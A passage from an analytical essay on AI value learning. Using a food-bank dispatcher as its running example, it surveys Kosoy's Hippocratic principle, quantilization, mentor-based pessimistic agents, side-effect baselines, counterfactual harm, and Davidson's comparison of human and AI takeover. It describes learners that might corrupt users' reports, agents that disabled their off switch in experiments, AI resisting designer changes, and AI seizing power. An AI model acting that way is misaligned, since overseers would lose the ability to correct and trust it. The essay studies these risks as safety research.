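She motivates the principle with a short argument. Suppose a user has a Hippocratic AI and could either run it or keep thinking about other designs. The comparison already includes thinking about other designs, because the user would do that if left alone. According to the user's own beliefs, running the AI is therefore at least as good, to within δ. The argument seems valid, but its conclusion is only as objective as those beliefs. A dispatcher who wrongly thinks that the pantries don't mind late deliveries could get a learner that delivers late and still meets the principle. The pantries' own beliefs don't appear in the formula. The argument also assumes that the user knows the AI is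 Hippocratic, which is the difficult part.

### Choosing from what the user might do

A learner can meet the principle trivially by handing every decision back to the user. Kosoy sketched a protocol that does better, and Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gives a corrected explanation of it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. The user and the learner share one set of controls, like a keyboard that either can type on. At each step the learner acts or lets the user act. The learner watches what the user tends to do, and she keeps reporting a timeline of how likely she is to have succeeded or failed at the task by various times if she continues without help. In Byrnes's example, she might give herself a 0.01% chance of succeeding within the hour, a 0.01% chance of failing, and a 99.98% chance of still working on the task.

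With enough practice, the learner may predict better than the user which actions will later make her more optimistic, but it should not simply take those actions. Some actions are traps, meaning mistakes that nobody can undo, and a learner that experiments freely will discover them only by making them. The protocol therefore leaves the experimenting to the user. Other actions corrupt her reports. Suppose the user is a dispatcher who occasionally mutes the complaints line at the end of a hard day. Her reports then become more optimistic while the deliveries get worse, and a learner that maximised her optimism would mute the line every day.

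Kosoy's answer is quantilization. Given a thousand possible plans, an optimiser takes the best one, while a quantilizer picks at random from the best hundred, say. In the protocol, the plans come from the learner's model of what the user might do over the next hour, and each plan's rating is the prognosis she would report at the end of that hour.

If the user herself would do something corrupting in that hour with probability ε, and the quantilizer keeps a fraction φ of the plans, then the quantilizer will do something corrupting with probability at most ε/φ. In the worst case, it rates every corrupting plan above every honest one and keeps all the corrupting plans. Their share then rises from ε to ε/φ, because only a fraction φ of the original plans remains.

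Byrnes gives the example of a user who is 99% confident that she will not fail within the hour. If she is right, her own chance of a trap or a corrupting act is at most 1%. The learner draws five plans from its model of her and takes the one with the best expected prognosis, which works much like keeping the top fifth. The chance of a corrupting act is then at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, which is the worst-case chance that at least one of the five plans is corrupting. Drawing more plans would find better ones but also raise the risk.

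| Plans drawn | Highest chance of a corrupting act | Chance that at least one plan is among the user's best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Whether five draws are worth the risk depends on how much better the plans are than the person's own. Suppose the task is to get the whole district through the winter without any pantry running out, and the dispatcher has a 40% chance of managing this alone. Corruption counts as failure, so the learner does better than she would only if it succeeds in more than 42.1% of the other 95% of cases, which seems a modest improvement. But if she already had a 96% chance, five draws could not be shown to help even if every uncorrupted plan succeeded, and the learner would have to draw fewer plans or hand the decision back to her.

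The timeline matters because people mostly want help with tasks they would probably fail at. If the dispatcher has a 60% chance of failing by spring, and corruption could account for all of that risk, five sampled plans for the whole winter could include a corrupting one 99% of the time, which would make the bound useless. However, somebody who expects to fail eventually rarely expects to fail in the next hour. The learner can therefore act briefly and return control. If her forecast has improved, the improvement is probably genuine, because she has probably not been corrupted yet. The learner can then repeat this, gradually improving her chances of success.

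Kosoy presents all this as evidence that the principle is feasible, but the principle does not require quantilization. The learner is instructed to maximise the user's expected utility within the Hippocratic limit, and other methods might do that better, for example by assuming the user is approximately rational.

Kosoy also thinks that a Hippocratic AI would be corrigible, meaning that it would not resist changes its designers make to it. She points out that if the designers' mistakes could ruin the AI's values, the same mistakes could ruin its corrigibility. One has to assume that something works, and she assumes that the AI has reliable information about what the user does and wants. Under that assumption, the AI may resist a change only if it is confident that resisting is harmless. It would need a plan that stays close to what the user might do and also ends with the user reporting that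 all is well, and such a plan probably doesn't exist.

### What if the user cannot judge the best actions?

Computers beat people at chess partly by making moves that people think are bad. In the discussion of Kosoy's proposal, one commenter worries that a Hippocratic AI could never do this, because it would improve on humans only by passing through situations that humans recognise as good. The commenter admits that an engine restricted to moves people approve of might still beat them all. But people might approve of many of its moves for the wrong reasons, and a powerful system could exploit such errors.

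Kosoy replies that anyone deciding whether to run an AI has to go by their own beliefs, because that is what acting rationally means. Those beliefs can include trust in a method. Someone who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game has good reason to trust it without understanding why it works. In her model the user is good at judging, but the AI has information and actions that the user lacks. The commenter agrees that this is an improvement but would not want an AI to assume it when inferring the commenter's own values. That reservation seems right, because a chess engine has a record of wins and losses that anyone can check, while a learner that proposes a surprising trade-off between hunger and waste has no comparable record.

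The commenter also imagines an AI with a strong goal of turning off the stars, which it reaches through a long series of steps that each look human. Repeated quantilization would then give little protection. Kosoy answers that her protocol has no such long-term goal. Each manoeuvre aims only at the user's evaluation at its end. The commenter accepts the correction and adds that it relies heavily on her estimates.

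The multiplication also applies to the dispatcher's errors. If she reports a 1% risk for the hour but the true figure is 4%, five draws could raise the risk to about 18% while the learner's estimate stays below 5%. A learner that relied on her reports would need to check them against what happened, which would take a very long time for rare disasters. Kosoy accepts that her assumptions about people are simplifications. Her method is to solve the problem for a well-behaved user first and then relax the assumptions one at a time.

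Safety also reduces performance. Kosoy expects her protocol to play chess much better than its user but worse than a program designed only to win, and concedes that it might not match an unconstrained AI. The learner could still do things that the user would manage only with luck, but it could not follow a long sequence of actions that the user would almost never take, even an excellent one. This loss may be acceptable for weekday dispatching.

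Byrnes instead doubts whether anyone could build the learner. The safety argument requires it to predict accurately what the user will do next and how she will later rate the result. He accepts that a system that could do both would be no more dangerous than the user working alone, at least through its intended outputs. But to predict what a researcher is about to write, the system would have to come up with the same original idea first and work out its consequences. Byrnes suspects that this requires a kind of learning in which the system pursues its own goals as it thinks, and that such learning is dangerous by default. A safety proof that doesn't account for this danger therefore seems too easy to him.

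Kosoy agrees that the system would need that kind of learning and says she is trying to formalise it. She compares her approach with cryptography, where a proof can rule out every attack, under its assumptions, without anyone listing the attacks. Both may be right, since a theorem can be sound even if its assumptions are very hard to meet. Dispatching is a much easier case than research because similar plans recur every week.

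### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) does not use the user's forecasts. Its agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action and can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that people already trust. The environment can depend on everything that has happened so far, and it never resets.

The agent starts with a list of world-models, which are complete accounts of how observations and rewards follow from actions, and a list of possible descriptions of the mentor. Both lists may be infinite. Cohen and Hutter assume that each contains the truth, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive level. They assume nothing else about the mentor.

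At each step, the agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the mentor's expected reward. The mentor decides if that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case expected reward by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case expected reward is zero.

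Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and the chance that the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor, as in their toy example, where heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½, and the mentor flips a fair coin, averaging ¾. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time, whatever its level of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter expect larger improvements over human mentors because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real, but their argument for this is informal.

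"Eventually" is a serious limitation, because the theorem doesn't specify how long the agent will take to catch up. It also compares the agent with a person starting from the situation the agent has already created. If a learner drives away the food bank's largest donor in its first month, its performance in the second year is compared with that of a dispatcher who has lost that donor too. Kosoy's inequality would count the loss, because it compares the whole course of events with the AI to the course without it.

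A separate theorem covers that kind of damage when it involves events that have never happened, such as the loss of the donor or the release of expired formula. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, and nobody has to define the event in advance. For any such event, the agent's list contains a model that agrees with the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, the two models make the same predictions, so observations cannot change their relative probability. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the zero-reward model, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

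The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the agent's initial probability for the gloomy model. If that probability was one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999. The designers can't calculate the right β for an event they haven't thought of, though a long initial period under the mentor's control would help by making the true model more probable. The theorem also covers only events simple enough for the agent's models to compute. Nobody could run the general version of this agent, because the calculations are intractable, but Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its properties.

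### Asking about unfamiliar cases

A learner that makes a small mistake on each of a thousand days may do little harm on average, but if each mistake carries a 0.01% risk of killing someone, the chance that nobody dies is only about 90%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the daily chances of avoiding catastrophe instead of adding up rewards. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. They want total regret to shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows, while the learner asks the mentor about a smaller and smaller share of cases.

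The learner sees each case as a point in space, so that similar cases lie close together. When it asks, it finds out what the mentor would do. It never observes how risky an action was, since in real life one sees only whether disaster struck. What makes learning possible is an assumption called local generalization. For any two cases x and x′,

| safety in x of the mentor's action for x − safety in x of the mentor's action for x′ | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

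where L is a fixed number. If the dispatcher sent chilled milk to a school on a warm day, doing so on a slightly warmer day should be nearly as safe as whatever she would choose then.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of cases a learner asks about falls to zero, its regret can approach 1, the worst possible value, even when the mentor never causes a catastrophe. Their proof divides the cases into many small groups, so that the learner cannot infer the mentor's choice in one group from her choice in another. There are too many groups for the learner to ask about most of them, so it has to guess in the rest and is often wrong. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over a long enough period the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

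The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is not too complex. The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension measure this complexity by how many arbitrary patterns of decisions the class can produce. With the VC dimension, cases must also arrive somewhat randomly, so that no adversary can choose each one exactly. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of policies that disagreed with her. These random questions keep mistakes rare. To limit the harm from the mistakes that remain, the algorithm also asks whenever the current case is far from every case in which she is known to have taken the action it is considering.

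Both regret and the share of questions then fall to zero, but the speed depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions that describe a case. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T decisions, and the bound on the share of questions like T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million decisions, these expressions equal 0.01 and 0.10 for one dimension, but 0.52 and 0.72 for ten. A learner may do much better than its worst-case bound, but a food bank with ten relevant features could not conclude from this theorem that the learner would save the dispatcher much time.

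The algorithm never receives the safety scores, so it behaves the same whatever they are, and its guarantee holds simultaneously for every way of scoring safety that satisfies local generalization. This is attractive where values are constructed. The board could disagree about what counts as a catastrophe and still know that the learner will come close to the dispatcher on each member's definition. However, the mentor's policy must stay fixed. A dispatcher who worries about waste on Monday and hunger on Tuesday breaks that assumption unless the day of the week is part of the case.

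### What if the mentor is bad?

Suppose the dispatcher is careless with formula and has only a 60% chance of going a year without poisoning a child. A learner with a 59% chance has a regret of 0.01, which looks excellent. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bound means little if the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe herself. They think high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use the system if no such mentor exists.

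Cohen and Hutter's agent depends less on the mentor's values because it pursues rewards that don't come from her. If she wastes food and the reward penalises waste, the agent is free to waste less. But someone still has to choose the reward, which raises the same problem. The theorem also protects only against unprecedented events, and the mentor sets the precedents. Once she has sent out expired formula, the theorem no longer protects against that. If the mentor is careful, the protection is strong, because under a similar condition on complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything she would never do.

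Under Kosoy's principle, a user with bad values gets an AI that serves those values at least about as well as she would have herself. Kosoy's earlier work on delegation required more of the user, who had to avoid traps entirely and take the best action at least some of the time. The newer protocol allows a user who sometimes blunders, provided she can estimate how likely she is to do so soon. She does not have to be kind, so the guarantee also covers a selfish dispatcher who forecasts her own failures accurately.

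One could instead compare the learner with someone better than the person making the decisions. A commenter on Kosoy's proposal imagines an AI that shadows a physician and predicts both what a good physician would decide and how the patient would do as a result. If the actual decision looks much worse, and the AI has data on enough similar patients to predict this reliably, it calls for a second opinion. At the food bank, the learner could flag a doubtful plan for the deputy to review without taking over the dispatching. This would catch some of the mistakes that a learner that follows one dispatcher would repeat, but somebody first has to decide whose plans count as good.

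## What counts as the status quo, and for how long?

If a food bank's board wants its value learner to be "no worse than the status quo," it could mean at least three things. It could compare this spring's deliveries with last spring's, before the learner arrived. It could compare them with the deliveries the dispatcher would have made this spring if the board had never bought the learner. Or it could compare them with the deliveries that would follow if someone switched the learner off tonight. By now the dispatcher may have found another job and the volunteers may have forgotten the routes, so almost any plan would beat switching off, and the learner would pass mainly because the food bank had come to depend on it.

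### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers who study side effects have formal versions of all three comparisons. A side effect is a disruption that a machine causes on the way to its goal, such as breaking a vase that stood on the shortest path. Designers cannot list every vase in advance, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

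task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A large enough reward can still justify an irreversible change, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. The designer must also choose the baseline, and each obvious choice can reward the wrong behaviour.

One choice of baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that this can penalise the agent because the hands of a clock have moved. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carrying a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish would irreversibly change the starting state, so the agent takes it off the belt. A learner with this baseline might try to stop two pantries from merging because they were separate when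 it arrived.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it whole counts as a continuing deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

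The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that one step. Rescuing the vase then incurs a penalty only once, and the agent gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. Some damage takes time to appear, so the researchers also project both courses forward, assuming the agent does nothing more. This baseline fails when the agent is driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. The same problem arises for the food bank that can no longer manage without its learner.

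Turner and colleagues explain what each baseline takes for granted.

| Baseline | Assumption | Behaviour it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world was already in good order | Taking the customer's sushi |
| Inaction | Events would have put the world in good order by themselves | Rescuing the vase and then breaking it |
| Stepwise inaction | People and other processes keep restoring good order after each thing the agent does | Spilling coffee because the car would have crashed |

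Krakovna and colleagues tested the sushi and vase cases in small simulated grids, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the unwanted behaviour 0. Agents with no penalty averaged 0.8 in the sushi case and 0.98 in the vase case. With the starting-state baseline, the sushi score fell to 0 under two of the three ways of measuring distance. Most penalties with the inaction baseline led to offsetting, while the stepwise baseline avoided both faults. The researchers designed these grids to expose bad incentives, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the faults would occur elsewhere, but they show that a badly chosen baseline can be worse than none.

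The measure of distance also matters. A measure that only registers whether the agent can get back to the baseline gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Turner and colleagues instead measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals:

penalty = sum over goals i of | Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing) |

Q_i is how well the agent could do at goal i after that choice. The goals don't have to come from the designers' real aims. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This is useful if values are constructed, because an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue whichever ones people later settle on.

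The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. If it covered only losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off switch without penalty, because staying on leaves it more able to pursue every goal. Some of Krakovna and colleagues' agents did this when trained with a losses-only penalty and the inaction baseline. But penalising gains can discourage an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

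More recent work still requires someone to choose a baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' method, which uses a designated baseline action. The newer method adjusts the strength of the penalty during use to control how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

### Harm that an average conceals

Even if everyone agrees on the baseline, a comparison of average results may miss harm to individuals. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of those 40% recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but everyone who dies under treatment 1 would also have died without it. Treatment 2 kills people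 regardless of whether they would have recovered, so half of those it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

Counterfactual harm measures this difference. It is the expected shortfall against a default action:

expected harm = average over patients of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

The maximum counts any gain as zero, so one patient's recovery cannot cancel another's death. Expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's average utility minus the default's always equals benefit minus harm. The figures below count survival as 1 and death as 0.

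| | Survival | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (the default) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A system that maximises average survival is indifferent between the treatments. The Hippocratic principle also ranks them equally if its hypotheses specify only survival rates, because it averages the outcomes under each hypothesis before it counts any loss. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the harm from each action's utility, where λ is the designer's aversion to harm. If λ is 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8 but treatment 2 falls to 0.7.

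Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 for a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens, which never harms her. It could also cancel the investment and give back her $80. This removes all the risk but leaves her worse off whenever the investment would have returned more than $80, about 58% of the time.

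Nobody can observe counterfactual harm directly, because no patient both receives and does not receive a treatment. If a trial finds that 50% of patients survive without a treatment and 80% survive with it, the treatment may have killed nobody who would otherwise have lived, or as many as 20% of all patients. Richens and colleagues need a causal model of how treatment and recovery are related in each patient to get the figure of 10%. The food bank has the same difficulty telling which families went hungry because of the learner and which would have gone hungry anyway.

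The measure also depends on the default. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and a standard clinical policy when judging a negligent decision. Suppose treatment 1 is already standard care, and a patient's response to one treatment reveals nothing about the response to the other. Then treatment 2 has a harm of 16%, because 16% of patients would die under it but would have lived under treatment 1. If treatment 2 were standard care instead, treatment 1 would also have a harm of 16%. A harm-averse hospital would therefore keep whichever treatment it already used, only because that treatment came first.

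Custom may settle the default in some cases. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), a customer leaves no tip. In countries where waiters don't expect tips, a reasonable default is no tip, so the customer has only failed to benefit the waiter, but where the default is to tip, the customer has harmed the waiter. The paper accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the default in harder cases, such as euthanasia. They could also disagree about the pantry whose manager phones most often. If the learner stops sending the extra crates, it has harmed that pantry if the default is last year's deliveries, but not if the default is an equal share.

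### Human values will change anyway

The board can make a reasonable guess at what the dispatcher would have done with a weekday's deliveries. Over a century, though, even the values people would use to judge the deliveries may change. The economist Robin Hanson has made this point about fears of AI. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* describes him as treating these fears as part of a broader fear of the future and of changing values. If our descendants will reject much of what we care about with or without AI, then an AI-shaped future should be compared with one in which human values have also drifted, not one in which present values last forever.

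In his interview with Daniel Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the capacity to adapt that once made civilisations robust. He expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive successor to replace it unless humanity changes course radically.

One reply is that human drift has limits that AI drift may lack. Across cultures, people have similar bodies, depend on others as children, and mostly want food, company and affection. An AI system need not share any of these constraints, so its values could move further and faster. Hanson's side can respond that the first such systems will probably fill social roles similar to people's current ones, which would limit how far their values drift for a while. Neither argument includes a numerical estimate of how far human or AI values would move.

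A better reply, I think many readers would find, is not about AI at all.

A commenter under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that people should understand value drift robustly and in detail before they allow much of it, whatever its cause. Civilisation may have a billion years ahead of it, so spending more than the next ten on the problem seems reasonable. The commenter admits that this risks never making progress and permanently stifling the future. The commenter accepts that the default may be bad but does not treat it as the standard for judging AI. If human values are heading somewhere terrible, that is a reason to try to change course, and it does not excuse an AI system that would take them somewhere equally terrible.

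The comparison also becomes harder to define as more people use the learner. A system that millions of people consult will influence the preferences it then learns from. To say how values would have drifted without it, someone has to imagine a society much like the actual one but without a tool that shaped its work, schooling and arguments, and there may be no single answer.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

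People sometimes compare AI with a much worse alternative than gradual drift, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize control of the world. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that people still profit from subtler selfishness during their lives, whereas developers can monitor an AI system constantly and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson finds current systems more patient, honest and selfless than most people, and expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would.

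But as Davidson recognises, comparing a random human with a random AI system is a mistake, because only some of each would seize power. Suppose 90% of possible AI systems score 8 out of 10 for how well they would use power, and the other 10% score 0. Among people, 80% score 6 and 20% score 2. The average AI system is better, at 7.2 against 5.2. But if only those who score below 3 would seize power, an AI system that does so scores 0 and a human who does so scores 2. Because possible AI values are more widely spread, the AI system that seizes power can be worse than the human who does, even when the average AI system is better than the average human.

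Davidson answers that seizing power depends less on having bad goals than on lacking respect for rules and for other people's control. Training might produce decent goals without producing that respect. Human usurpers are likely to be unusually ruthless, and some would be vengeful or sadistic. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous blunders, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

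The best reply to him is probably his own caveat about future training. Developers may train later systems mostly on automated tasks, such as software engineering, that reward whatever gets the work done. Those systems could develop drives to use resources efficiently and to avoid anything the task does not strictly require. Such a system might, without any malice, fill the future with something of almost no value to people. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalls that several people had earlier considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation. The commenter also complains that readers treat the "might" in the title as "will".

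Even if Davidson is right, his comparison assumes that a takeover happens and doesn't address how likely each kind is. It could help someone decide how to divide effort between preventing the two kinds, but it would not justify using a learner that might seize power unless the alternative was a human dictatorship.

### A forecast that nobody can check

The worse the forecast of the default future, the easier it is for a learner to pass. Suppose two experts agree that the world in fifty years would score 55 out of 100 with the learner. If one expects a score of 70 without it and the other expects 30, the first will reject the learner and the second will accept it. A company that wants to sell the learner has a motive to believe the worse forecast, and an institution that the learner would replace has a motive to believe the better one.

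The board can test its forecast over short periods. It could choose twenty pantries at random for the learner, leave the other twenty with the dispatcher, and compare them after six months. A whole civilisation can't run this test because there is no second civilisation to serve as a control group. People will see only the future that follows from their choice to use or refuse the learner. In this case the Hippocratic principle relies on the user's own beliefs, so a user in despair would accept a learner that a more hopeful user would turn down.

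The board could treat forecasts as it treats disputed weights, and require the learner to do at least as well as the default under every reasonable forecast. If reasonable forecasts of the default's score include both 30 and 70, a learner that scores 55 fails. This rule stops pessimistic forecasts from helping the learner pass, but it lets the most optimistic forecaster block approval. Alternatively, the board could approve the learner for one year at a time and compare results before each renewal. That avoids long forecasts, provided that the food bank can still return to the default.

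### Does the status quo deserve the benefit of the doubt?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that putting the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a change often reflects status quo bias, defined as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% preferred the reliable service at its higher price. Differences in the two groups' needs seem unlikely to explain this pattern.

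Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad overall, and that decreasing it would be too, has to explain why the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Most possible amounts are not better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were. At the food bank, the learner might propose giving hunger slightly more weight relative to waste. A board member who objects, and who would also object to giving it less, has to explain why the dispatcher's habits have the balance exactly right.

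One such explanation is that the dispatcher may have adjusted the balance for years in response to complaints, much as evolution has adjusted the size of the heart to the size of the body. The disruption of changing the balance may also outweigh the benefit, which is one reason the United States might sensibly keep its non-metric units. Or the possible losses from a change may be much larger than the possible gains.

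Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs. In their example, a poison that will cause mild brain damage enters the water supply, and people take a permanent gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to offset it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy with clean water, so someone who welcomes it in one case needs a reason to oppose it in the other. The agent that took the sushi off the belt made the mistake this test exposes, treating its starting point as worth defending simply because it came first.

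The test is less decisive for a value learner than for a small change in a single quantity. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that it is weaker for large changes, because a wide range of amounts is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. Handing all dispatching to a machine is a large change, and it alters many things at once. Another difficulty is that people's values may be partly constructed by the arrangement they live under, in which case some loyalty to that arrangement may be one of their values and not a mistake about them. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which about 90% of students kept whichever gift they had received at random, a mug or a chocolate bar. They allow that the students may have grown attached to their gifts, which would not be irrational. They would count such attachments among the consequences of a change, but they warn that people can overestimate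 how strong they are.

Changes that nobody can undo are a separate reason for caution. Turner and colleagues imagine designers who observe an agent's mistakes and correct its goals, round after round. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting its goals does not repair the equipment. The same applies to a learner that drives away the people who could have replaced it.

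Delay can be justified even when a change looks good on average. Suppose a permanent change is equally likely to gain the food bank 10 points or lose it 8, so making it now is worth 1 point on average. If waiting a season loses 1 point but reveals which result to expect, the board can go ahead only in the good case, and waiting is worth half of 10, minus 1, or 4 points. Bostrom and Ord write that uncertainty favours the status quo only when the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Here the expected gains are larger, yet the board should still wait. If it could easily reverse the change after a season, it could learn the same thing by trying it.

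This argument holds only if waiting produces information and little is lost in the meantime. But a board that postpones its decision may learn nothing, and values, staff and institutions will keep changing while it waits.

### What waiting can cost

The clearest attempt to quantify the effects of refusal concerns self-driving cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and some people thought automated vehicles should be nearly perfect before anyone could buy them. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. The model compares early and late introduction in 500 possible futures, and the paper works through one of these comparisons in detail.

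| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers adopt the later cars faster. The early cars save few people at first, but they improve as they cover more miles, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer than human drivers were when the model appeared. Early introduction saved more lives than waiting in most of the 500 futures in the near term, and in all of them in the long term. *The Enemy of Good*, the full report, states the long-term result more cautiously, saying that waiting led at best to about as many deaths as early introduction and at worst to more than half a million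 additional deaths.

These figures depend on the assumptions users give the model. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that it does not predict how fast automated vehicles will spread or improve. Users supply those assumptions, along with how much people would drive in a future without automated vehicles and how safe ordinary cars would become. In the two worked scenarios, growing demand for travel increases deaths in the future without automated vehicles. A status quo with more deaths again makes the new system look better, because a 10% improvement then prevents more of them. The result also depends on the cars learning from miles on public roads. If developers could make them nearly perfect by simulation alone, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths.

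Kalra thinks the right threshold for approving a car probably lies somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. If regulators approved a car as soon as it beat the average driver, a crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry, which might lead to more deaths than a delay would. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of a company developing automated vehicles at the time, and states that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the report.

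The case carries over to value learners only in part. Almost everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better, and crash records can test at least the short-term claims. A regulator can also take a dangerous model of car off the road, although this doesn't undo the deaths it has already caused. The food bank's weekday dispatching resembles this case fairly closely. If the dispatcher loses 12% of the food and the learner would lose 9%, a food bank that handles 1,000 tonnes a year wastes an extra 30 tonnes for every year it waits, and it can test the learner on a few routes while the dispatcher keeps the rest. No one can estimate nearly so well how much would be lost by delaying a learner that would reshape the values of a whole society, and no one could recall such a learner in the same way.

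## Can people tell whose moral decisions are better?

The food bank can weigh the food it throws away, but the other half of the board's measure is a blind vote of staff and recipients, in which the learner needs at least 55%. Philosophers proposed such a test for machines in 2000, and AI developers now use similar votes to train chatbots. The board could check how often voters pick the better plan if there were a fact about which plan is better, but when values are constructed, it first has to work out what a vote is evidence of.

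### The comparative Moral Turing Test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a moral version in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). They liked the idea partly because judges who disagree about ethical theory could still take part. But a conversation tests how well a machine explains its moral views, and on some theories its actions are what matter. They therefore suggested giving judges descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, without details that would identify either.

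A machine could still fail this test by behaving too well. If one of two agents always admits its mistakes, a judge may correctly guess that it is the machine. To avoid this problem, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a comparative Moral Turing Test, in which the judge sees the same unlabelled actions but says which agent is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not pick it significantly more often than they pick the human.

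They worried that this might set the standard too low, because people are far from morally ideal. They also worried that judging by totals would let good days make up for a very bad one. A learner could win the vote on nineteen days, leave a shelter without food on the twentieth, and still pass. One remedy they considered was to require that the learner not lose any single comparison, which is close to dominance. But under such a strict rule, a learner could fail because of a judge's mistake. If judges wrongly prefer the human's action 5% of the time, a learner that is never worse would still lose at least one of twenty comparisons about 64% of the time.

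Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the whole approach. They think a test that grew out of imitation is open to deception and may pass a machine that reasons badly. They prefer verification, in which designers build a system whose decisions follow from explicit norms that people can inspect. The comparative version avoids part of this objection, since the machine no longer has to resemble a human, but deception remains possible because the judge still sees only what the descriptions include.

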